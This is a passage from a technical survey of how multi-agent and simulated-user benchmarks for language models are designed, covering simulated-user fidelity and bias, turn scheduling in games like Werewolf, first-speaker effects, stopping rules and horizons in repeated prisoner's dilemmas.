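By this standard, the user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the episodes in which the assistant succeeded. The standard is strict, since a user that met each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, would still fail 26% of conversations. The figure therefore shows that small violations are common, but not that they invalidate a quarter of the successes.

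The kind of violation matters more. The most common failure was giving information too early, which users did in 480 cases. In one telecoms task, the user opened with a name and phone number before the assistant asked for either. Such disclosures lowered the assistant's pass rate by only 0.04 on average, and in more than half of the comparisons the rate was higher. Users departed from their goal in only 134 cases, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome they should have refused, but the pass rate in those cases was 0.52 lower.

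These figures compare episodes with and without a violation, so they don't prove that the violations caused the whole difference. A difficult task could lead both to violations by the simulated user and to failure by the assistant.

When the simulated user volunteers information early, the task becomes easier even if the reward doesn't change. Among successful episodes, the assistant made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user had volunteered information. In the telecoms tasks, the assistant earned a reward of 0.947 with either Sonnet-4-6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user. The tests were partly different, though, because Sonnet's fidelity was 0.474 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.737.

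Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per user, and Claude both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. In the telecoms tasks, they could check the users' actions without a judge. Users missed a required action in 54 of 658 episodes, and Claude had marked every criterion as passed in 23 of those, so the judge misses some violations.

### Simulated users compared with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by having participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chat with the same GPT-4o assistant that simulated users had faced. Each person completed 4 of 18 retail tasks from tau-bench. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

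On these tasks, the assistant succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants. The averages are close because larger differences cancel out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. To stop such differences from canceling, the researchers averaged their absolute sizes:

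$$\text{error} = \sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 percentage points.

The selection of tasks probably inflates this number. An assistant that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. If a task is chosen because the assistant failed it five times, the assistant is likely to do better on the next attempt, even with the same simulated user. The levels also seem unstable. When the researchers asked the simulated user to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new prompt, but some tasks would probably have moved if they had repeated the runs with the old one. Running the selected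 tasks again with the simulated user would have given a fairer comparison.

Differences between groups of people don't depend on this choice. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 19 percentage points among participants over 55, although one of those groups had only 22 people. A benchmark with one simulated user can't measure such a gap.

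Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers misread things and leave things out, and an assistant needs to cope with that. Simulated users were more precise and more polite, using words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

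Making a simulated user sound more human wouldn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, distinguish between resembling people in conversation and reproducing the successes and failures that the same assistant has with people. Simulation methods ranked differently on these two standards. Their own method, which turns recorded conversations into instructions for the simulated user, came closer to real users' success rates and failures than other persona-based methods did, and sounded about as human.

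The human participants in *Lost in Simulation* were also following a script, about a keyboard they had not bought. Their behavior is better evidence than a language model's of how people write and misunderstand, but a customer who had paid for the keyboard might check the exchange more carefully.

### When the user changes the ranking

If every assistant lost the same number of points with a stricter user, the choice of user wouldn't matter for comparing them. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, provide a test. Their assistants watch a simulated person using a phone and offer help without being asked, for example by proposing to add soap to a shopping list. The simulated user accepts or rejects each proposal. Three models played the user with four assistants, in 50 scenarios that each ran four times. The table shows the assistants' success rates:

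| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

The assistants' ranking by success depends on which model plays the user, though the weakest assistant always comes last. Gemini 3 Flash is about 10 points behind Claude when GPT-5-mini plays the user and 8 points ahead when Qwen does. Both gaps are around three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Nathani and colleagues write that the order stays the same with all three users, which is nearly true of how often users accept proposals, where Claude always comes first, but not of success.

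Claude was the strictest user and accepted at most half of any assistant's proposals. This compressed the scores, leaving the top three assistants within a point of one another. In a benchmark with Claude as the only user, these three would have appeared equally good.

### Why one benchmark found little difference

Zhao and colleagues report much more stable results. With Qwen3.8-27B as the assistant, the success rate stayed between 30.7% and 36.0% across four user models. They conclude that performance is fairly robust to the choice of user model.

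Part of the disagreement with *UserProxyBench* may be statistical. Each success rate comes from 150 runs. If the runs were independent, the difference between two rates would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. Chance alone could produce the range that Zhao and colleagues saw, but their data are also consistent with a real difference as large as the 7.6 points among six of the users in *UserProxyBench*.

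The simulated user's effect on scores also depends on how hard the tasks are. In *UserProxyBench*, the assistant's reward varied by 0.298 across users in retail but by only 0.046 in banking, where it never exceeded 0.458. When an assistant fails most tasks because it can't find or apply the right policy, a better user helps it pass only a few more. BizAgentBench resembles the banking tasks because it has 789 documents, some of them outdated, and an assistant fails if it breaks a rule along the way, even if the final result is correct.

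A third possibility is that Zhao and colleagues controlled their simulated users better. With their original prompt, the user broke the turn-taking rules in 4 of 50 tasks, by approving several transactions at once or by continuing to act before reporting back. A revised prompt specified the order of actions and when to return control, and the violations disappeared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the prompt made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$.

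The fix was also for turn-taking rather than disclosure. The users in *UserProxyBench* had an explicit rule against volunteering information but broke it hundreds of times, so clear wording isn't always enough.

Disclosure could have a large effect on success in BizAgentBench. When Zhao and colleagues put everything the customer knew into the opening request, the success rate of another assistant, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. Early disclosure barely affects the reward in *UserProxyBench* because getting a phone number early only saved GPT-5.5 a question it would have asked anyway. But the customer's facts in BizAgentBench include limits on fees and conditions for approval, which an assistant may never ask about or may forget over more than a hundred tool calls.

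A talkative user would therefore raise scores on BizAgentBench considerably. Since the scores hardly moved, the four user models probably revealed about the same amount. Difficult tasks and a tightly specified customer seem to explain this stability better than the idea that scores generally don't depend on which model plays the user. To check this, researchers could run the seven users from *UserProxyBench* on BizAgentBench's tasks and count how many details each one discloses before the assistant asks.

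### Users that favor one assistant

A simulated user that is a little kinder to one assistant than to the others would make the ranking wrong, even though every conversation might look natural and follow the instructions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing checks would detect this bias.

The researchers began with recorded sessions of real people working with AI agents on websites, games and designs. A simulated user replayed each session with a new agent. The researchers then deliberately damaged the simulated user in ten ways, for instance by changing its goal, making it quit early or telling it to accept broken work. In the favoritism test, they told the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and give that agent warmer feedback. A check passed if it scored the damaged replays reliably lower than the undamaged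 ones.

Of the four existing sets of checks, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six kinds of damage, VISTA detected five and Sim2Real detected none. All four missed favoritism, likely in part because most of them test whether a conversation is realistic or faithful to the user's instructions, and a lenient customer can be both. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the same user treats different agents.

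Some checks even scored bad simulated users above normal ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all the normal users with ones that approved broken work, VISTA's best measure almost always scored the replacements higher. They may look consistent because a user that approves everything rarely contradicts its instructions.

Their own method does detect favoritism. It counts how often simulated users accept, correct or reject each agent's work, ranks the agents by satisfaction, and compares this with a ranking based on real users. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

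$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best of six simulators reached a tau of 0.67, putting 30 pairs in the same order as real users did and 6 in the opposite order. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism and ranking combined reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order.

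Favoritism lowered agreement by 0.04, a small but reliable drop. The method is much better at spotting a thoroughly biased group of users than a slightly biased one. It correctly told a biased group from a normal one 99% of the time when every affected replay was biased, but only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, when a tenth of those replays were biased.

The method also needs a trustworthy ranking to compare with. Zhou and colleagues had about 1,000 real sessions per agent, more than most designers have. They used the same judge model to interpret real and simulated reactions, so if it misread one agent's real users, it might misread the simulated ones too. They also designed both the damage and the method, so detecting all ten kinds of damage is weaker evidence for the method than the same result from an outside check would be.

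Even a simulated user that works properly can be too lenient to distinguish between agents. In one session, the simulated customer wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. It called two agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered two image files and the other supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator.

Designers who have no ranking from real users can check for favoritism by having several models play the user and seeing whether any assistant does unusually well with one of them. Nathani and colleagues found no sign that models favor assistants built on the same model. Claude's proposals had the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, but Claude accepted fewer of them when playing the user than either of the other two models did.

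## Who acts when

Either side can open the chair negotiation. If the buyer opens at 60 dollars, the seller hears a low number before naming its own, but it gets a clue about how much the buyer might pay. If the seller opens, the positions are reversed. The order of turns can therefore help one side without changing anyone's limit or goal. The *scheduler* is the part of the environment that decides who may act at each step.

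### Simultaneous, round-robin and random turns

SocialGym's engine has three schedulers. In a *simultaneous* phase, all agents act in the same turn, so no agent can react to another's move. In a *round-robin* phase, they act one at a time in a fixed cycle. In a *random* phase, the software picks one agent for each turn.

With two agents, round-robin turns produce the usual exchange of offers. In a simultaneous version of the chair negotiation, both sides would write down a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. A buyer who writes 84 and a seller who writes 76 would trade at 80. Neither could respond to an opening offer, so the result would depend on how well each guessed the other's price.

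Guessing is much harder when players must match each other exactly. In the final of Dead Last, a SocialGym game, three players share 100 points only if all three propose the same split. He et al. found that players agreed on a split in 40% of finals when they could talk first, and in 2% when they could not.

The random scheduler can leave some players without a turn. In the published procedure, the software picks an agent at random each turn, regardless of who has already acted, and the phase lasts as many turns as there are agents who may act. With six players, a given player has a $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, chance of never getting a turn, so silence is weak evidence about a player's willingness to talk. To have everyone speak once in an unpredictable order, a designer can shuffle the list of players and then go through it.

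### A night and a day in Werewolf

In many games, only some roles act in each phase. SocialGym's scheduler handles this in the same way for every game:

1. It lists the eligible agents, meaning the living players whose role may act in this phase.
2. It lets all of them act if the phase is simultaneous, and one of them otherwise.
3. It adds one to the phase's turn counter.
4. It ends the phase once the counter reaches $T$, where $T = 1$ for a simultaneous phase and $T$ is the number of eligible agents for the other two.
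5. When a phase ends, it resets the counter and starts the next phase.

The software makes a new list before every turn, so dead players drop out of both the cycle and the count.

SocialGym's version of Werewolf has six players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. The game repeats a cycle of three night phases and two day phases, a discussion and a vote. The night phases use round-robin turns. For this example, suppose that the discussion does too and that the vote is simultaneous. The werewolves kill Anna, an ordinary villager, on the first night, and the village votes out the werewolf Ben the next day. The other ordinary villager dies on the second night.

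| Phase | Who may act | Turns in first cycle | Turns in second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Living werewolves | 2 | 1 |
| Inspection | Seer | 1 | 1 |
| Potions | Witch | 1 | 1 |
| Discussion | All living players | 5 | 3 |
| Vote | All living players | 1 | 1 |

If the vote were round-robin and everyone could see earlier votes, the first voter could sway the rest. Weak models are especially easy to sway. In Insider, a word-guessing game in which one player secretly knows the answer, He et al. saw a Qwen3-1.7B player make an accusation that the other copies of the model repeated word for word.

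The procedure can also skip a living player when someone dies in the middle of a phase. Suppose four players act in round-robin and the second eliminates the first. Two turns have passed and three players remain, so the phase ends after one more turn, and one of the last two players never acts. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of players at the start of the phase and skipping anyone who has died since.

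### Bidding for the floor

Round-robin gives everyone the same number of turns, including players with nothing to say, and a player who has just been accused may have to wait to answer. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) used bidding instead. In a bidding system, each player states before every turn how urgently it wants to speak, and the highest bidder speaks next. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, an accused werewolf might bid 9, a Seer with new information 7 and a villager with no evidence 2.

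Bids can show whether a model bids higher when it has something useful to say. But if high bids carry no penalty, a model can always bid 10, and if every model does this, the tie-breaking rule decides who speaks. A model that tends to bid high will also get more chances to persuade the others, so a benchmark should publish each model's bids and share of the speeches along with its win rate.

Foaster's benchmark, which builds on *Werewolf Arena*, uses a more structured rule. Each day's discussion has three rounds, and in each round a player may speak once or pass. Anyone who speaks must first declare a stance. Players defending themselves go first, then those accusing someone, then those offering analysis. This lets accused players answer quickly, but a player can also declare a defense just to speak early.

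### Talking without turns

Nobody assigns turns in a group chat, so each participant has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. A language model produces text only when software calls it, so it needs a mechanism for deciding when to speak. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built such a mechanism in *Time to Talk* and tested it with people in Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf.

Their software repeatedly prompts a model to choose between sending a message now and waiting. If the model chooses to send, a second call writes the message. Both calls used Llama-3.1-8B. With $n$ active players, the software compares the agent's share of the messages with $1/n$. If the share is lower, the prompt includes encouragement to speak, and if it is higher, an instruction to listen more. Once a message is written, the agent waits one second per word to imitate typing. Messages that arrive during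 the wait do not change the reply, so it can be out of date when it appears, as a person's can.

The agent joined 21 games of 7 to 12 players. The 64 human participants knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. In an average daytime phase, the agent sent 4.28 messages and a person sent 4.54, and the pauses between messages were also similar. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that the agent's timing closely mirrors that of people. Part of this similarity comes from the prompts, which push the agent toward an average share of the messages, and from the typing delay, which slows it down. Running the agent without them would show how much the model itself contributes.

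After each game, 59.6% of the people correctly identified the agent, while random guessing among about seven other players would succeed only about 15% of the time. The researchers still say players struggled to detect it. The agent's wording probably gave it away more than its timing did. Its messages averaged 10.67 words, compared with 4.19 for people. Once players knew which one it was, they rated its timing 3.19 out of 5 and its similarity to a human 2.63.

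The agent won about as often as people did, but 21 games are too few to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points. The groups were especially likely to vote out whoever talked most. Talking a lot may make others suspicious, or players already under suspicion may talk more because they have to defend themselves.

Conversations without turns make it harder to compare models. A model that takes ten seconds to reply gets fewer chances to speak than one that takes two, so its score partly reflects the speed of its servers. If the benchmark isn't meant to test speed, the designer can use a simulated clock that counts the same time per word for every model.

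### What the first speaker gains and loses

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, found that an agent can lose privacy by speaking first. Five agents, each managing a private calendar, must schedule five meetings of three participants each. For each meeting, the participants first talk and may also contact other agents. Those agents can then move earlier meetings out of the way. Finally, each participant independently commits to a time, and the meeting succeeds only if all three choose the same one.

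After each meeting, Zou and colleagues asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted changes toward the truth as lost privacy, measured in calendar slots beyond a fixed allowance. First speakers lost 4.71 slots' worth of privacy, compared with 3.78 for later speakers. All seven models lost more when they spoke first, with differences ranging from 0.50 slots for Llama 4 Maverick, which could be due to chance, to 1.30 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers note that the first speaker often proposes times or rules them out before seeing how much the others will reveal.

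Speaking first had little effect on the quality of the schedule. The penalty for moving existing appointments exceeded that of the best possible schedule by an average of 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for later ones. For individual models, the difference ranged from −0.99 to +1.31. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they vary so much that speaking first might still moderately worsen some models' schedules.

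Speaking first is an advantage in debates. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) teamed a strong model with two copies of a weaker one to answer 798 multiple-choice questions. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority in the last round determined the team's answer. Ten such teams answered every question twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it last.

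To measure influence, the researchers looked at questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the team chose one of the two.

| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer prevailed | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Team's accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Influence changed by 21 points but accuracy by only about 2, partly because the influence figure covers only about 45% of the questions, and partly because the strong model may also be wrong when the models disagree. In either order, the teams were on average more accurate than the strong model alone (62.32%).

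The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of speaking first and facing a majority. When the strong model speaks last, it has just read two answers from copies of the same model, which probably agree. Placing the strong model in the middle would help separate the effects. The agents' instructions also matter. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable in the last position, its influence rose by 9.55 points and the team's accuracy by 1.64.

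*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) found a similar advantage in debates between two agents running on the same model, which argued opposite sides until they agreed. The agent that spoke first won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and on which side opened. The researchers suggest that training models to please users may make them too ready to agree.

The rules may also contribute, because the responder gets the first opportunity to give in. Suppose an agent gives in with probability $c$ each time it hears an argument. The opener wins if the responder gives in first, which happens with probability

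$$c + (1-c)^2 c + (1-c)^4 c + \cdots = \frac{1}{2-c}.$$

With GPT-OSS-120B, debates without hostile language lasted 7.69 turns on average. That corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.15, so the opener should win 54% of the time. It won 66%, though that sample also included longer, hostile debates. In this simple model, the rules explain only a small part of the opener's advantage. Real debates are less regular, since an agent's readiness to give in probably changes as the debate goes on.

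### Why order matters less in some settings

In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 12 models play three strategy games, with each model moving first in some rounds and second in others. For most models, the win rates in the two positions differed by at most five percentage points. With roughly 180 rounds in each position, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

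Three models had larger gaps. Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, while Qwen-Max's and ChatGPT-4o's were 16.7 and 21.7 points higher when they moved second. The last two gaps are hard to explain by chance. Move order can therefore matter a lot for a particular model even when it makes little difference to most.

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had models propose laws and vote on them. The first proposer's rule won 12% of the time in ten-member groups of different models and 25% of the time in five-member groups where every agent ran on the same model. They conclude that mixing models weakens the first proposer's advantage, but group size may explain nearly all of the difference. A proposer picked at random would win about 10% of the time in the mixed groups and 20% in the same-model groups, so the first proposer did 1.2 times as well as chance in the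 former and 1.25 times as well in the latter.

These results may differ because agents read different things before they act. In a debate, the responder has to address the opener's argument before making its own. The models in the strategy games submit complete plans independently, so the first mover cannot persuade the second. In *NomicLaw*, the agents also write their proposals independently, and several proposals compete for votes, so the first agent has less chance to frame the discussion.

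In some settings, the last position has the advantage. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others, separate from TERMS-Bench, in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers varied the order in which those views appeared in the debate. Later views had more influence. Because the views were already written, the first one couldn't shape the rest the way an opener can in a live debate.

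The studies also used different models, tasks and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could compare the usual debate with a version in which every agent writes its opening argument before reading anyone else's. If the opener's advantage comes from shaping the replies, it should shrink in that version.

### Balancing the order

Suppose two models are equally good negotiators, and whoever opens gets the better deal 60% of the time. If one of them opens 80% of the episodes, it will come out ahead in

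$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56,$$

or 56% of them. On the Elo scale, that would give it a lead of about 42 points over an equally good model. If each model opens half of the episodes, the figure returns to 50%:

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.50.$$

Choosing the opener at random achieves this balance only on average. In 20 episodes, there is about a 12% chance that one of the two models opens at least 14. It is safer to play each episode twice, with the same limits but the opposite order.

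To check whether SocialGym's random seat order affects the results, He and colleagues rated models separately in early and late seats. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93, which is good evidence that seat order has little effect on which models rank highest. Early seats could still have an advantage, because one that helped every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

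With three agents, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each agent in every position once. But B speaks directly after A in two of them and never directly after C, so A has more opportunity than C to influence B. Adding the orders CBA, BAC and ACB corrects this imbalance. CalBench balances who speaks first, but its later positions depend on fixed seats. Zou and colleagues therefore compare first speakers with everyone else, but not second speakers with third speakers.

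The chair negotiation should also balance which role opens. If the buyer always opens, an advantage from opening will look like an advantage from being the buyer. Each model should therefore play both buyer and seller, and in each role it should open in some episodes and respond in others.

Balancing who opens removes the order bias from a model's average score, but the average can still hide differences between how well it opens and how well it responds. Suppose one model gets the better deal in 70% of the episodes it opens and 30% of those in which it responds, while another gets it in 50% of both. Both average 50%, although the first is much better at opening and much worse at responding than the second. A benchmark should therefore publish a separate score for each position. In customer service, for example, the customer usually speaks first, so a company choosing an assistant should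 look at how well it responds.

Even a separate score can reflect more than one skill. A model may do well as a responder because it isn't easily swayed or because it makes good use of what the opener has revealed. The simultaneous version of the chair negotiation has no opening offer to resist or learn from. If a model does better there than as a responder, the opening offer is probably swaying it. If it does worse, it is probably learning from the offer.

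## When an episode ends

The *stopping rule* is the set of conditions that end an episode. A negotiation over the chair can fail because one side leaves, the software stops it while the two sides are still haggling, or a server crashes. The payoff is the same in all these cases, so a benchmark should also record which condition ended the episode.

### Eight kinds of ending

| Ending | Example | What the designer still has to check |
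|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | The shop has exchanged the right keyboard | Whether the model met the whole goal |
| Agreement | The buyer accepts 80 dollars | Whether the price respects both limits |
| Voluntary exit | The buyer leaves a seller who wants 95 | Whether a deal was possible |
| Counterpart's exit | The seller leaves after five low offers | Whether the evaluated model provoked it |
| Elimination | The village votes out the last werewolf | Whose play led to it |
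| Turn cap | Round 10 passes without a deal | What would have happened next |
| Time limit | Five minutes run out | The same, and whether the model was slow |
| Technical failure | The model's provider stops responding | Whether a rerun gives a usable result |

A voluntary exit can be the best ending, as in the episodes that Zhang and colleagues built so that no price suits both sides.

An episode can also meet two ending conditions at once. If the buyer accepts in the last permitted round, the episode ends both in an agreement and at the turn cap, and two programs might label it differently. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, avoids this with a fixed rule that gives each episode exactly one reason for ending. Episodes that end because of the model's behavior or a resource limit count in every average. If the infrastructure fails, the software reruns the episode once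 with the same random seed and keeps both records, so readers can check that reruns did not replace bad results. A timeout counts as a normal ending if the software can still score the state of the task, and as a technical failure if nothing is left to score.

### Who may declare success

In a negotiation, both sides have to agree, so neither can declare success alone. In a customer-service test, the assistant might end the conversation before finishing the job, or a lenient simulated customer might end it by accepting a poor result. A software check of the result is safer, such as tau-bench's check of the shop's database.

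Signaling that an episode is complete is separate from scoring it. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), where agents control a simulated robot, the environment sets a completion flag and a separate program evaluates the task, so a flagged episode may still get less than the full score.

Some goals have no such check. *EmoLLM* (2026) tests emotional support, and an automatic evaluator judges after each turn whether the conversation has reached a satisfactory resolution. The first positive verdict counts as the moment of success, so the risk of a false success grows with each turn. An evaluator that wrongly declares success in 3% of turns would do so at least once in 46% of 20-turn conversations, since $1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$. Requiring two positive verdicts in a row would reduce this risk.

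Failure to agree also needs a definition. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve models argue as a jury, and the software declares a hung jury after three voting rounds in which nobody changes their vote. Those rounds take 36 turns of argument, and most deliberations end well before the cap of 150 turns. The paper concludes that its hung juries reflect a real impasse rather than a lack of time. Three rounds without a changed vote are better evidence of an impasse than reaching a cap would be, but the rule can stop a deliberation one round before a juror would have changed sides. Letting a sample of hung juries continue to turn 150 would show how often jurors change their votes later.

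### Capped episodes and failed ones

In the first section's example, a cap of five offers stops the buyer just before the sixth, which the seller would have accepted. Another buyer, facing the same seller, gives up after five offers. Both buyers gain nothing, but a higher cap would help only the first.

Suppose a model plays 100 negotiations in which a deal is possible, and 60 end in a deal, 10 in an exit and 30 at the turn cap. Counting the capped episodes as failures gives an agreement rate of 60%. Leaving them out gives 60 out of 70, or 86%, which would reward a model for stalling whenever it was about to fail. Publishing all three counts is more informative, because readers can then see that the rate could have been anywhere from 60% to 90% with more turns, provided the agents would have played the same way up to the cap.

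The same limit can affect one model far more than another. *Mind2Act World* limits an agent's simulated time and allows it at most 150 decisions. In the standard setting, one of these limits ended 47% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 450 episodes, 12% of GPT-6 Astra's and 1% of Gemini-4-Argon's. Higher limits might raise DeepSeek's score, but they could hardly change Gemini's, because Gemini ended 409 of its episodes itself.

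How a benchmark treats runs that reach the cap can matter as much as where the cap is set. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) used recordings of a coding agent's unrestricted runs to calculate the effect of a cap that about a quarter of them would reach. Ending those runs as failures saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the share of solved tasks by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the software instead submitted the agent's unfinished work at the cap, the share fell by at most 4.3 points.

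*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gives its agents one extra turn after they reach a limit. In that turn, they can submit an answer but can't run experiments. An agent that never submits gets the score for an empty answer, and that score is included in the average.

In the chair negotiation, the equivalent would be a final turn in which the buyer can only accept or refuse the seller's last price. This would give the seller a new advantage. A seller who knows that the buyer can't make another offer might ask for 88 dollars, and a buyer who wants as much money as possible would accept in order to gain 2 dollars. If a benchmark uses such a turn, each role should make the last offer equally often.

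Caps on the number of turns also affect tests that look for failures. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a judge reads every reply in a mental health conversation and ends it as soon as the model crosses a professional boundary. If the conversation reaches the cap, the judge records it as safe. A model with a 5% chance of crossing a boundary on each turn would be recorded as safe in 60% of 10-turn conversations but only 36% of 20-turn ones. The study also measures the time until the first violation, which is therefore easier to compare across tests than the share of safe conversations.

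### How the horizon changes the right move

The *horizon* is how long an interaction will last and what the agents know about that. It can change which move is best even when nothing else does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they earn these points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
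| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

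Repetition can encourage cooperation, because a player who defects now may suffer for it later. But suppose both players know that round 15 is the last. Defecting in that round can't be punished later, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 15 whatever happens before it, cooperating in round 14 can't earn any goodwill, and they defect there too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Two players who reason this way get 15 points each, instead of the 45 they would get by cooperating throughout.

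A known maximum number of rounds has the same effect, even if the game may end earlier at random. If everyone knows that no game goes beyond round 15, nothing follows that round, and players can again reason backward from it.

Cooperation can survive if the game has no known last round. Let $\delta$ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. If A always cooperates, it can expect

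$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \cdots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

If A defects now, it gets 5 points in this round. B will defect from then on, so the best A can do is to defect as well, for 1 point a round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \cdots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, so $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. Permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half.

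| Chance that the game ends after each round | Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |

Permanent retaliation is the harshest possible punishment. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, A can defect and then win back B's cooperation, so the threshold rises to two thirds. The 10% and 25% games also pass this test, and the 75% game fails both tests.

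Passing the test makes cooperation reasonable but doesn't make defection a mistake. If the other player always defects, defecting is the best reply at any horizon. Scoring a move as wrong therefore requires knowing the horizon, what the players knew about it, and something about the opponent.

### Tournaments with a known chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used exactly these payoffs and ending probabilities. Their main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next of five phases. Before each move, the language models received the payoffs, the probability of ending and the history of the match. They cooperated at these rates:

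| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behavior fits the calculation, since it mostly cooperated on one side of the threshold and almost never on the other. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when cooperation was least advantageous. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini had disappeared by the third phase.

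The models also explained each move. Gemini rarely cooperated in the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In one case where it did, it had calculated that the match would last 4 rounds on average. The correct average is 1.33, and 4 is the average for a 25% chance of ending, where cooperating would have made sense. Scoring the move alone would have recorded this arithmetic error as a failure to respond to the match's expected length.

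Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed along with the horizon. In the last two phases of the 75% tournament, about two thirds of the players were copies of Gemini, so many of its moves were against an opponent that was almost certain to defect. Its 2.2% therefore reflects its response to both the horizon and its opponents. Repeating the tournaments with a fixed population would separate the two effects.

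The matches also had a cap of 30 rounds, which about 4.7% of them would reach at the 10% setting. The paper doesn't list this cap among the information the models received. If the models had known about the cap, the backward argument would have applied from round 30, and the theoretical prediction would have been constant defection in every tournament.

### A horizon that the players never knew

A mistake about the horizon can change what a result means even when the moves stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected such a mistake in their own paper, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Seven language models had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, exchanging messages before each decision. The first version of the paper said that the games had a random horizon of 7 to 15 rounds and that the players knew the upper bound. When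 the researchers checked their records, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds. The prompt included the current round number but no information about how many rounds would follow.

The first version compared the models with players who defect in every round. That is the right benchmark when players know the maximum number of rounds, but these players didn't know of any maximum. A model that thought another round was at least 50% likely had good reason to cooperate with a partner who might retaliate.

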